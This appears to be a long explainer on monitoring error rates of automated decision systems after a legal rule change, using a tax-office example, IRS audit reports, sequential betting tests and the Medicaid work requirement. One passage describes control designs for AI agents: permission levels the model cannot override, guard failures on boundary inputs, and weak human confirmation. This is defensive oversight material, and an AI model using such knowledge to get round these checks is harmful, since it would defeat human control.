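Its guarantee against false alarms also depends on the assumption that cases the second model wrongly marks as likely errors do not become more common. If the second model was trained on mistakes made under the old cap, nothing in that training would lead it to mark a well-documented claim for 4,000.

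Garg and colleagues prove that every such method has this kind of limit. Even with perfect knowledge of the old cases, their answers and the new inputs, one can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the new cases. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) states a related theorem that if only the right answers change, no combination of error scores based on the inputs beats chance.

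In the earlier example of the office and the rumour, the share of claims for round amounts rises from 8.5% to 12%. If more people are rounding their figures, and a round claim is as likely to be invalid as before, about 11% of all claims are now invalid. If the rumour has instead attracted more invalid claims of the usual sort, 20% are invalid. The inputs used here are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the share of round amounts whether a system that approved everything had an error rate of about 11% or 20%.

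A wrong assumption can make an estimate worse than no estimate. In the music-service example, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues compared two methods. *Importance weighting*, the usual reweighting of old cases to correct for covariate shift, assumes that the customers have changed. *Optimal transport* pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old answers, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

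| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption held. When both changes occurred, reusing the old score was better than either method. The researchers' own method reproduces the known faults on old data and reweights the customers. It generally gave better estimates than the alternatives, but in their twelve-week example it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled.

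Another option is to compare the system with an outside model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and uses the result in place of the missing answers. This improved performance estimates on a range of datasets. But after a rule change, the method helps only if the outside model applies the new rule. A language model whose training data ended in September would also approve the claim for 4,000, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

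A few right answers may supply the missing information. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which experts provide the right answers to at most 1% of recent cases. The method trains a second model on these answers and raises an alarm when the two models start to disagree more often. On internal data at the telecommunications company Ericsson, its alarms were 57% more precise than those of the best comparable method, with 99% fewer expert answers. For the tax office, 1% is 100 claims a month. In a typical January sample of that size, about 12 claims would lie between the two caps, and an examiner who knows the new rule would refuse all of them.

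## Test the error rate with checked cases

A *check sample* is a random selection of cases that someone decides again by a reliable method. It measures the error rate directly, so it can reveal a rule change that leaves the system's inputs and outputs unchanged. Rechecking 100 random claims a month, at ten minutes each, takes an examiner about 17 hours. The examiner would find about two wrong decisions in December's sample and about 14 in January's.

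The tax office already learns some right answers from appeals and audits, and using them would cost nothing extra. But these answers arrive late and come from an unrepresentative selection of claims.

### Why appeals and audits miss the new mistakes

When the cap falls, the new mistakes are all wrong approvals. Few people appeal those, so the number of appeals hardly changes.

Audits usually target suspicious claims. Suppose the office audits the 300 claims each month with the lowest confidence scores from its software. The software still gives a well-documented claim for 4,000 a 98% chance of being valid, so these audits would find few of January's 1,176 extra mistakes.

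The IRS has the same difficulty on a larger scale. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, covers models that help choose which tax returns to examine and what to look for in them. One model suggests three issues to examine on an individual return. Its last run for 2021 returns was in February 2023, four months after the first examinations of those returns could begin, so most examination results came too late to improve it. Large-business examinations that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average.

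Early results can also mislead. IRS managers told TIGTA that examinations that find nothing to change tend to close sooner. Suppose an office starts 100 audits at the same time. Half find an error and take a year, while the rest find none and take three months. After six months, the office would have only the 50 results without errors.

The recorded outcome may not be the right answer. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, looked at IRS audits of people who claim refundable tax credits. If someone doesn't answer the IRS's letters before the refund is due, the IRS withholds the refund and counts the audit as one that led to a change. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the audits selected by the main automated system ended without an answer. IRS officials accepted that some of these people were probably entitled to the money, although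 earlier research had not suggested there were many.

Unanswered audits affect the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was. The IRS uses this rate to judge how well it selects returns. If 60 of 100 audits find an error, 10 find none and 30 get no answer, the rate is 10%. Without the unanswered audits, it is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. The IRS also plans future audits from past results, so GAO warns that the agency could select people who are unlikely to reply instead of people who owe tax. When the IRS piloted a new scoring model, the no-change rate fell, but the model also picked a high share of cases that closed by default.

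### What the IRS had not measured

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS had no sufficient process to check whether its selection models worked better than the methods they replaced. The IRS had tested models before using them, with random-sample pilots for individual returns and past audit results for others, but it had no comparable testing afterwards. TIGTA recommended a measurement plan that would also correct "model drifts", and cited major changes in tax law as a reason to re-evaluate a model. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

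Retraining on recent returns doesn't replace such a plan. The IRS's model for mid-sized corporations estimates each line of a return from the other lines and flags large differences. The responsible division told TIGTA that it had reduced the risk of drift by always training on the latest year. This keeps the model up to date with what companies report, which may differ from what the law allows. If the tax office used such a model and most claimants overlooked the lower cap, the model would treat a claim for 4,000 as normal.

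The IRS had not revised some older parts of its systems for a long time. GAO found risk scores from 2001 that varied by sex. A second scoring model, used from 2009 until it was replaced in 2024, could give a return a lower risk score than another even when the first return had triggered every warning rule the second had, plus others. Officials said they had regularly evaluated the 2001 rules, but mostly by the no-change rate.

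GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in the IRS's first inventory in August 2022. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the system would benefit the agency, and the inventory omitted several tools for building criminal cases. Officials also told GAO that staff cuts would mean fewer audits, and so less data for retraining models when new tax laws change how people behave. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The IRS policy on AI governance does call for processes to monitor the performance of high-impact systems in use.

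A chatbot is easier to check than an audit model, because a tester can ask it questions on any day and read the answers. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports such a test of an IRS chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI. In March 2025 the auditors found that 29 of 206 question paths needed improvement, some because they led to broken links. The chatbot failed to recognise or inadequately answered 44 of 53 search terms, in some cases displaying computer code. These counts cover only the auditors' test items, so the failure rate for taxpayers' own questions could be quite different.

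The IRS had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy. It asked users whether the information had helped, but did not collect or review their replies. Its usage statistics for the related live chat service were also unreliable. At one point they showed one employee handling 603 conversations at once, when the software allowed three.

None of these reports traces an error to a change in the law. They are relevant here because an agency that doesn't continually measure its systems' accuracy would struggle to notice when a rule change reduced it.

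### How to draw the check sample

Every claim needs a known chance of being selected for checking, including those the system approves with high confidence. The IRS has a programme of this kind, the National Research Program, which examines a statistically representative sample of taxpayers. TIGTA reports that the agency had also begun to review a sample of partnership returns that its model had rated as no risk. This is sensible because any cases the model missed would be among those returns.

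The examiners should decide each claim without seeing the system's decision, and they must know the rule that applies. If they never received the notice about the lower cap, they would also approve the claim for 4,000, and the check would count that approval as correct.

Some claimants will not send their receipts. The office shouldn't drop these claims from the sample or count them as errors, the way the IRS does. If examiners resolve 90 of 100 sampled claims and find 14 errors among them, the error rate in the sample is between 14% and 24%. The office can narrow that range by pursuing the missing receipts.

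A purely random sample is inefficient when the office already suspects a particular group. Suppose it checks 50 claims between 3,000 and 5,000 and 50 others. It then weights each group by its share of all claims:

error rate = 0.12 × (error rate between the caps) + 0.88 × (error rate elsewhere)

If every claim between the caps is wrong, chance affects only the second part. The standard error, which measures how far off such an estimate typically is, falls from 3.4 percentage points for 100 purely random claims to 1.7. An office that missed the notice would not know to sample this range separately, but it could still do so for small groups on its dependency list, such as home-office claims.

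### Older monitors and the problem of repeated looks

One way to monitor an error rate is the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. The chart keeps a running total that rises with each defect and falls slightly with each good item, but never below zero. It signals when the total exceeds a set threshold.

Two later methods came from research on data streams. The Drift Detection Method (DDM, 2004) records the lowest error rate a model has reached. It gives a warning when the current rate is about two standard deviations above that, and signals drift at three. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN, 2007) keeps a window of recent results and compares the older and newer parts at different split points. If their averages clearly differ, it discards the older part.

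DDM's three-standard-deviation rule resembles an ordinary significance test, which limits false alarms only if it is run once. If the office runs a new test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Repeatedly testing the same growing body of data also raises the false alarm rate. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that a 5% test on roughly normal data produces a false alarm 14% of the time if run five times and 19% if run ten times, and the rate approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

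The office needs an anytime-valid test, which it can run after every checked claim. If it instead committed to testing once a year, a rule change in January might go unnoticed until December.

### How a bet becomes a test

One way to build an anytime-valid test is to bet repeatedly against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. The office starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each checked decision being wrong. The amount it holds measures its evidence against the claim.

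To choose the stake, the office needs a rate to bet on. If it suspects 13.8%, each result multiplies the evidence by the probability of that result at 13.8%, divided by its probability at 2%:

wrong decision: 0.138 / 0.02 = 6.9

right decision: 0.862 / 0.98 ≈ 0.88

At an error rate of exactly 2%, the bet is fair, because each claim multiplies the money by an average of 0.02 × 6.9 + 0.98 × 0.88, or about 1. The office can expect to gain money only if the error rate is above 2%, and it loses money on average if the rate is lower.

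Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often someone can get lucky at such a game. For a player who starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and makes only fair or losing bets,

P(the money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Suppose the player stops on reaching 100. If this happened more than 1% of the time, the average final sum would exceed 1, which is impossible without favourable bets. An alarm at 100 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 1% over the whole life of the test, even if the office checks the sum after every claim.

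After 20 checked claims, the evidence depends on the number of wrong decisions:

| Wrong decisions | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 4 | 291 |

Four wrong decisions out of 20 are enough for an alarm, while three call for more checks.

### How many claims it takes

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the average delay easy to estimate. If the true error rate is 13.8%, each claim adds on average

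0.138 × ln 6.9 + 0.862 × ln 0.88 ≈ 0.156

to the logarithm of the evidence. The alarm needs ln 100, or about 4.6, so it takes about 4.6 / 0.156, or 30 claims. The actual average is a few claims higher, because the last error usually carries the evidence past 100.

The same calculation for smaller changes gives much longer delays, even if the office places the best bet for each one:

| True error rate | Wrong decision multiplies by | Right decision multiplies by | Claims to an alarm | Time at 100 checks a month |
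|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% (lower cap) | 6.9 | 0.88 | 30 | 9 days |
| 5% (more self-employed claimants) | 2.5 | 0.97 | 280 | 3 months |
| 4% | 2 | 0.98 | 580 | 6 months |
| 2.6% (new home-office definition) | 1.3 | 0.99 | 5,500 | 4½ years |

These times do not include the wait for receipts or for the examiner's decision.

The last row shows why small groups need their own samples. If the error rate for home-office claims jumps to 60%, a test of those claims alone that bets on that rate would usually reach 100 after three or four checks. The general sample contains only about one such claim a month, so the office would have to select extra ones deliberately. Running ten separate tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 10%. Raising the alarm line to 1,000 for each test brings that maximum back to 1%, but detecting a jump to 13.8% then takes about 44 claims instead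 of 30.

A bet on the wrong error rate can miss a real rise in errors. The bet on 13.8% tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 6.2%. At 4%, which is twice the limit, 100 checked claims would typically reduce the evidence to about 0.01, and the alarm would probably never sound. The office can guard against this by staking half its unit on 13.8% and half on 4%, then adding the two results. In the worst case, one bet has to grow 200-fold by itself, which lengthens the delay only from 30 to about 34 claims at a 13.8% error rate and from 580 to about 670 at 4%.

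A low error rate before a change also delays the alarm. If the office starts its bet on 13.8% in December and checks 100 claims at an error rate of 2%, the evidence typically falls to about 0.0002. The alarm then takes about 85 January claims to go off instead of 30. The office can avoid this delay by starting a new test on every effective date in its legal calendar. To catch changes it has not heard about, it can start one every month. Twelve tests a year with an alarm line of 1,200 keep the yearly false-alarm probability at 1%, and the alarm then takes about 45 claims.

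CUSUM avoids the same problem by never letting the total fall below its starting point, but this weakens its guarantee. With an alarm line equivalent to 100, it will eventually raise a false alarm, though on average no more than once per 100 checked claims.

### Bets that adjust themselves

The office may have no particular error rate in mind. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a test that sets its stakes from recent results. Write ε for the limit and z for the result of a check, with 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. After t checks, the evidence is

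Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

λ sets the size of each stake. With ε = 0.02 and λ fixed at 6.02, this is the bet with multipliers of 6.9 and 0.88. The test remains valid if λ changes from claim to claim, as long as each value depends only on earlier results and stays between 0 and 1/ε.

Their rule estimates the mean μ and the variance σ² of the earlier results and sets

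λ = (μ − ε) / (σ² + (μ − ε)²)

with a maximum of 1/(2ε). When the estimated error rate is at or below the limit, λ is zero and the evidence stays where it is, which reduces the loss during good months. The estimates can also come from a window of recent results so that they respond faster after a change, although too short a window makes them erratic.

This rule is cautious for a limit as low as the tax office's. Once μ has settled at 13.8%, λ is only about 0.89, and each wrong decision multiplies the evidence by 1.87. The evidence then takes about 65 claims to reach 100, on top of those needed to learn the new rate. An office that can guess the likely damage from a rule change should put at least part of its stake on that guess.

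Timans and colleagues tested their method with an error limit of 10% and a false-alarm limit of 10%, repeating each experiment 50 times. In one experiment, they gradually mixed photographs of house numbers into a stream of ordinary object pictures, which a program had to tell apart. In another, a model trained on 11 years of satellite images labelled land use in images from the following five years. A third used about 12,000 measurements taken from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out.

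Watching the running average of errors gave early warnings but too many false ones. All the betting methods kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to detect changes. On the satellite images, the self-adjusting bet was the fastest of these methods. In these experiments, the right answer was available immediately after every prediction, so a tax office that waits weeks for receipts should expect slower detection.

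The wait can distort a test if errors take longer to confirm than correct decisions, as they do at the IRS. Correct decisions would then enter the test first and weaken the evidence of a high error rate. The office should therefore enter results in the order in which it selected the claims, even if one slow case delays the ones after it.

### Combine a few checks with many unchecked claims

The office checks 100 claims a month and leaves 9,900 unchecked. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both. A second program, such as a language model, supplies provisional answers for the unchecked cases, and the checked cases correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

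error rate = (share flagged among unchecked claims) + (share wrong among checked claims) − (share flagged among checked claims)

where "flagged" means that the second program disagrees with the system's decision. Suppose it flags 12.5% of the unchecked claims. Among the 100 checked claims it flags 11, while the examiner finds 13 wrong decisions. The estimate is 12.5% + 13% − 11%, or 14.5%.

If the second program and the examiner disagree on only 2% of claims, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the 100 checks alone. The gain disappears if the second program is wrong about the new rule. For example, a language model that still applies the old cap flags none of the claims for 4,000, checked or unchecked, so the estimate comes entirely from the 13 or 14 errors the examiner finds. The estimate is still right on average, so the office doesn't need to know whether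 the model applies the new law, as it would if it relied on the model alone.

A poor second program can also add random noise. The full method therefore multiplies both flagged shares by a weight η, which it can lower when the program doesn't help. The estimate stays unbiased only if the method sets each month's η before using that month's data.

An alarm requires more than a high estimate. The method calculates an upper bound for the error rate in the reference period and an anytime-valid lower bound for the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

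lower bound now > upper bound before + tolerated increase

Either bound may be wrong by chance, and the probability of a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds.

The upper bound can be too loose to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general formula, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the error rate observed in n checked cases, where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low. With 1,000 earlier checks and δ = 0.5%, that adds 5.1 percentage points. The upper bound on the office's 2% error rate is then 7.1%, so the test could never detect a rise to 5%. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter bound based on betting. A limit fixed by policy, like the 2% in the earlier calculations, needs no such bound.

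An average taken since the start responds slowly to a sudden change. After twelve months at 2% and one at 13.8%, the average is 2.9%. If the office tolerates an increase of one percentage point, this 0.9-point rise does not yet count as a harmful change, however many claims the office checks. Timans and colleagues instead test the error rate at each moment, which suits a rule that takes effect on a single day. With Zhang and colleagues' method, the office should restart the average on each effective date.

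Zhang and colleagues report that their method's detection is more accurate and timely than that of existing methods that use only checked or only unchecked cases. They tested it on image classification, a telecommunications task, and a language model whose answers a second language model judged. The last test is the most relevant to an office that wants to monitor automated decisions written in ordinary language, but none of the tests involved a rule change like the tax office's.

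### Tests for any change and tests for harm

The tests described so far raise an alarm when the error rate is too high. Other tests check for any change in the data, harmful or not. If a better scanner halves the number of errors, a test for any change may raise an alarm, but a test for harm should not.

*Conformal martingales* belong to this second family. They bet against *exchangeability*, the assumption that every order of the cases was equally likely. The method gives each case a strangeness score, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. It then ranks the new case among the earlier ones, breaking ties at random, and converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1 called a p-value. A low p-value means few earlier cases were as strange.

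If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value is equally likely. The office can therefore make a fair bet that multiplies its stake by 6.9 when the p-value is below 0.02 and by 0.88 otherwise, and Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. The score should come from checked answers, because a score based only on the amount claimed or the system's confidence would miss the lower cap, as the input monitors do.

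The standard version adds each new case to the earlier ones after testing it. Once the rule has changed, wrong decisions therefore accumulate in the reference data, and the next wrong decision no longer looks unusual. This is called *contamination*. Suppose the office begins with 100 checked claims, two of them wrong, and the error rate then jumps to 13.8%. After only about 16 more claims, low p-values are too rare for the bet to make money, and the evidence starts to fall, probably without ever having come near 100. With 1,000 earlier claims, 20 of them wrong, the new errors change the reference data more slowly, and the alarm comes after about 40 claims.

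Keeping the reference fixed prevents contamination, but any error in the reference persists. If a reference sample of 100 happens to contain no errors although the true rate is 2%, ordinary mistakes will keep looking unusual, and evidence of a change can accumulate when nothing has changed. A test with a fixed reference must therefore allow for sampling error in the reference, which makes its bets more cautious. An office with few old checks has to accept either some contamination or slower detection.

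WATCH, which Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2025, reweights the old cases, as importance weighting does, so that a mild, harmless change in the mix of cases does not set off the alarm. It also tries to distinguish a change in the right answers from a change in the inputs that is too large for reweighting to correct. At the tax office, it could distinguish a new cap from a moderate rise in self-employed claimants. But if the tax year is among the inputs, no old claim resembles a new one, and WATCH could report the lower cap as an extreme change in inputs. The office would still have to consult its legal calendar to find the cause.

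The guarantees against false alarms rest on different assumptions:

| Test | Can a harmless change cause an alarm? | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against a fixed limit (Timans and colleagues) | Only by chance | Each stake set before the result; an expected error rate within the limit at every check |
| Checked and unchecked cases (Zhang and colleagues) | Only by chance | Independent random samples in every period, with at least one checked case; a random reference sample; η set in advance |
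| Standard conformal martingale | Yes | Exchangeable cases until a real change |
| WATCH | Yes, but less often after mild shifts in case mix | Weights that correctly describe the change in case mix |

Seasonal variation breaks exchangeability every year, so a conformal test on raw claim amounts would eventually raise an alarm at a tax office where nothing is wrong. The first two tests tolerate seasonal variation as long as the error rate stays within their limits, so they are better for deciding whether to keep automating claims. Tests for any change are more useful for prompting an investigation.

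The guarantees cover only false alarms. After 20 checked claims without an error, the evidence against the 2% limit is 0.08, but a system with a 4% error rate would produce this result 44% of the time. Showing that the error rate is below a limit requires a bet in the opposite direction and usually many more checked claims, which matters when the office wants to restore a system's permissions.

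## Reduce confidence and permissions after a change

Once the evidence from its checks passes 100, the tax office has to decide what the software may still do without an examiner. It faces the same decision on 1 January if it heard about the lower cap but hasn't finished the new version. The right restrictions on the software differ, because an office that heard about the cap knows which claims the change affects, while one relying on its checks knows only that too many decisions are wrong.

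### What a date justifies and what an alarm justifies

A known effective date justifies reducing confidence and permissions before the software makes any mistakes under the new rule. The office has already worked out from the published text which claims are affected, so it can withdraw automatic approval for the claims between 3,000 and 5,000 that the new cap governs. If it waited for statistical evidence, it would issue wrong decisions in the meantime. The date gives no reason to restrict claims for 800 unless the dependency list shows that the old cap affects those too.

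An alarm from the check sample is evidence that the error rate is too high, but it doesn't identify the cause. It still justifies a broad cut in permissions, because the test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At an error rate of 13.8%, the software makes about 39 extra mistakes a day, or about 350 in the roughly nine days before the alarm. A week of investigation with the software still running would add about 270. The office should cut permissions first, then investigate, and narrow the cut when it finds the cause.

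An alarm from an input monitor justifies a smaller response, because it may be false, and even a real shift in the claims may not change any of the right answers. The office should check more claims from the group that shifted and leave the system's permissions unchanged until the results arrive. But if the data are obviously faulty, such as when one branch's amounts rise a hundredfold overnight, the office should hold those claims at once.

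### Count the old record for less

The office also needs a new estimate of the error rate. Suppose it checked 5,000 decisions from last year and found 100 errors, then checked 50 from January and found 7. Pooling the checks gives an error rate of 2.1%, close to last year's 2%, even though 14% of the checked January decisions were wrong.

The *power prior*, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the error rate is θ, the likelihood of x errors in n checks is proportional to θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. The method raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

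posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | new data) × L(θ | old data)ᵃ × initial prior(θ)

The power multiplies both the old errors and the old correct decisions by a. With a flat initial prior, the most probable error rate is therefore

(new errors + a × old errors) / (new checks + a × old checks)

| Weight a | The old checks count as | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 3.1% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 8% |
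| 0 | 0 | 14% |

The estimate depends largely on the weight chosen. The 8% estimate falls between the rates of 2% in December and 13.8% in January, so it describes neither month. A weight of zero comes closest to the January rate, but with only 50 checks the 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 27%. Some versions of the method estimate the weight from how well the old and new data agree, but 50 checks provide little data for this.

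If the office knows which claims the change affects, it can weight past checks of those claims separately from the rest of the record. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability to present conditions. Last year's checks of claims for 4,000 are still valid measurements of how the software performed under the old cap, but they no longer apply, so they get a weight of zero. Checks of claims outside the affected band keep a weight of one.

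Suppose that 4,400 of the old checks fell outside the band and found 88 errors. Of the 50 new ones, 44 fell outside and found one error, and all six inside found errors. The estimates are then

outside the band: (88 + 1) / (4,400 + 44) = 2.0%

inside the band: 6 / 6 = 100%

overall: 0.88 × 2.0% + 0.12 × 100% = 13.8%

Six checks is a small sample, but if the office has the text of the new rule, it already knows that the software gets these claims wrong. If the office doesn't know what caused an alarm, it can't assign weights this way. It should then base permissions on the new checks alone and keep the old record in case the cause turns out to be temporary, such as a broken scanner.

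### Cut along the affected set

Sending only the band to examiners costs far less than sending everything. The table uses December's mix of claims and ten minutes for each review:

| Claims sent to examiners | Reviews a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,000 and up to 5,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Above 2,500 and up to 5,000 | 2,200 | 367 |
| All above 1,500 | 4,000 | 667 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,667 |

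The first row already covers all 1,176 extra mistakes. Reviewing the other 8,800 claims would uncover only the 176 errors the software made before the change, or one for every 50 reviews. If the examiners have time for 2,000 reviews a month, a cut that covers every claim adds 8,000 claims a month to the backlog, which delays refunds for people with ordinary claims.

This works only if the office knows the boundary. If it doesn't, the wrong decisions that set off the alarm are the first clue. Suppose the office wrongly approved four claims, for 3,200, 3,900, 4,100 and 4,700. If errors were equally likely on any claim, the chance of all four falling in a band containing 12% of claims would be 0.12⁴, or about 1 in 5,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because the office chose the band after seeing the errors, and a band can be drawn around any four amounts.

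The office should therefore test its guess on fresh claims, perhaps 20 from inside the suspected band and 20 from just beyond each edge. Until it has the results, it can hold claims from a wider range for review. Starting that range at 2,500 instead of 3,000 adds 1,000 reviews a month. As checks near an edge find no errors, the office can move that edge inwards.

If the amounts have nothing in common, the office should next compare expense codes, branches, tax years and software versions. It should also ask its lawyers whether a court ruling or notice failed to reach it. If no pattern emerges, the office has to apply the cut to every claim.

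### Choose what the software may still do

The office has several choices for the claims it no longer trusts the software to decide:

| Choice | What happens to a well-documented claim for 4,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | An examiner decides without a suggestion | Takes the most time per claim |
| Advise only | An examiner decides after seeing "approve" | The advice is wrong |
| Require approval | The software drafts an approval for an examiner to confirm | Examiners may confirm by habit |
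| Lower the monetary limit to 3,000 | An examiner decides | Works only if the amount marks the boundary |
| Allow only reversible decisions | The software approves, but the office delays payment | Claimants wait, or have to repay |
| Allow only favourable decisions | The software approves | Lets every wrong approval through |
| Revert to written rules | A rule with the new cap refuses the claim | Can't judge whether a cost is "reasonable" |
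| Stop | The claim waits with all the others | Creates a backlog |

The right restriction depends on whether the new mistakes are wrong approvals or wrong refusals. Allowing only favourable decisions protects people when the danger is a wrong refusal, as in a benefits programme that has just tightened its conditions. At the tax office, all the new mistakes are wrong approvals, so this restriction would prevent none of them. Lowering the automatic approval limit to 3,000 would prevent them all and requires changing only one setting.

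Asking people to confirm the software's decisions is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. While the error rate is 2%, an examiner sees 49 correct drafts for every wrong one and has good reason to get used to agreeing. If examiners confirmed all 10,000 decisions in January and overlooked 40% of the mistakes, about 550 mistakes would get through. Abstaining is better for claims in the band, where the software's suggestion is almost always wrong.

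Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose monitoring the reviewers as well. They would record how long each decision takes and how often the reviewer rejects a draft or opens the evidence. They would treat approvals within seconds, unopened evidence and a quarter without a rejection as warning signs. The tax office can test reviewers more directly by mixing a few claims with known answers into the queue.

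A fallback can repeat the same mistake. The version that worked well in December, which the office would be likely to reinstall after an alarm, also applies the cap of 5,000. So might the examiners' handbook, an old set of written rules, or a language model with an earlier training cutoff. Weber and Taneja require a fallback to pass a check before the system may depend on it. Their check confirms that the fallback still runs with its model, prompt and tools, so December's version would pass despite this mistake. The office therefore needs to run its boundary tests on every fallback, including by giving a few claims to examiners.

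### Designs that attach permission to a task

Some researchers have designed automatic cuts for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, give each of an agent's skills its own permission level. There are four levels:

1. *Shadow*: the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
2. *Assist*: a person approves each draft.
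3. *Autonomous-sampled*: the agent acts, and a person checks a sample.
4. *Full*: the agent acts freely, and auditors look at the record afterwards.

The same sales agent might assess new customers at the full level and negotiate contracts only in shadow. A controller with fixed rules may lower a skill's level after a severe drop in performance, but only a person may raise it. Ordinary code outside the language model checks the level when the agent acts, so the model can't override a reduction. Larsen and Moghaddam propose this design in a position paper and have not tested whether it works better than the alternatives.

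The reason to cut a system's permissions more readily than to increase them is that a mistaken cut takes up staff time, while a mistaken increase can produce wrong decisions that nobody sees. This reason is weaker where delay does harm. A controller that stops benefit payments on a false alarm leaves people without money, so an automatic cut of that kind should be narrow and alert someone immediately.

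Setting permissions by skill is still too coarse for the tax office, because "Decide deduction claims" is one skill and lowering its level sends all 10,000 claims to examiners. In Weber and Taneja's finer design, each version of a skill has a declared range of inputs, and a guard passes everything else to a slower method that reasons through each case. The system can narrow this range without approval, but a person must authorise any promotion. The tax office would narrow the range from all claims to those outside the band.

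Weber and Taneja tested only part of this design, mainly how requests reach the right version and what that costs, on questions about a database and decisions about when to search documents. They did not report a test of withdrawing permission after a rule change, but their results show where a guard is likely to fail. A language model serving as the guard accepted 39 reworded questions, one of which got a wrong answer. It also accepted 50 questions written to lie near the limits of its range, and 13 of those got wrong answers. In nine of those 13 cases, it chose the right procedure but misread a value. For a monetary cap, comparing the recorded amount directly with 3,000 avoids this weakness.

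One of their triggers for withdrawal is a drift detector that tracks how often the guard fires. This is a form of input monitoring, so it could miss the lower cap.

Shajari's design lowers permissions when the evidence behind them stops applying, even if the agent hasn't changed. A trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets might, after a severe disruption, have to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval, or only make recommendations. Every change in permission gets a new version number, and software at the point of execution rejects any pending order approved under an earlier number.

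The tax office needs this last feature because a cut that affected only future decisions would still let pending payments go out. The office decides about 330 claims a day, of which 40 lie between the caps, and payments on those 40 may be waiting for an overnight run when the alarm sounds.

Shajari tested cuts, recovery and the rejection of outdated orders in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its own rules in one setting, and Shajari does not claim that it prevents harm elsewhere. Unlike the other two designs, Shajari's can restore permissions when new evidence arrives, up to a ceiling set by a person. The section "Restore permissions in steps as evidence accumulates" covers how much evidence should be enough.

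### The American Medicaid work requirement

A large real example of a partial cut is due to begin on 1 January 2027. States run Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, under federal rules. The July 2025 law that raised the cap on state and local tax deductions also made coverage for certain adults aged 19 to 64 depend on work or similar activities. According to CMS, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, people can qualify with 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, with at least half-time study, or with enough monthly income.

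*Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that about 18.5 million people could have to prove they comply with the work rules, unless they qualify for an exemption. State computer systems will do much of the checking, and many have a history of errors that can cut off eligible people.

The states had less than 18 months to prepare. CBPP, a research group that wants the requirement repealed, objects in *States Need More Time to Prepare for Medicaid Work Requirement* that they had to make many design decisions without adequate federal guidance. The detailed regulations came on 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline. They were issued as an interim final rule, which binds the states while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (Federal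 Register, 2026), has an effective date of 31 July and covers subjects including qualifying activities, exclusions, verification and the steps that follow noncompliance.

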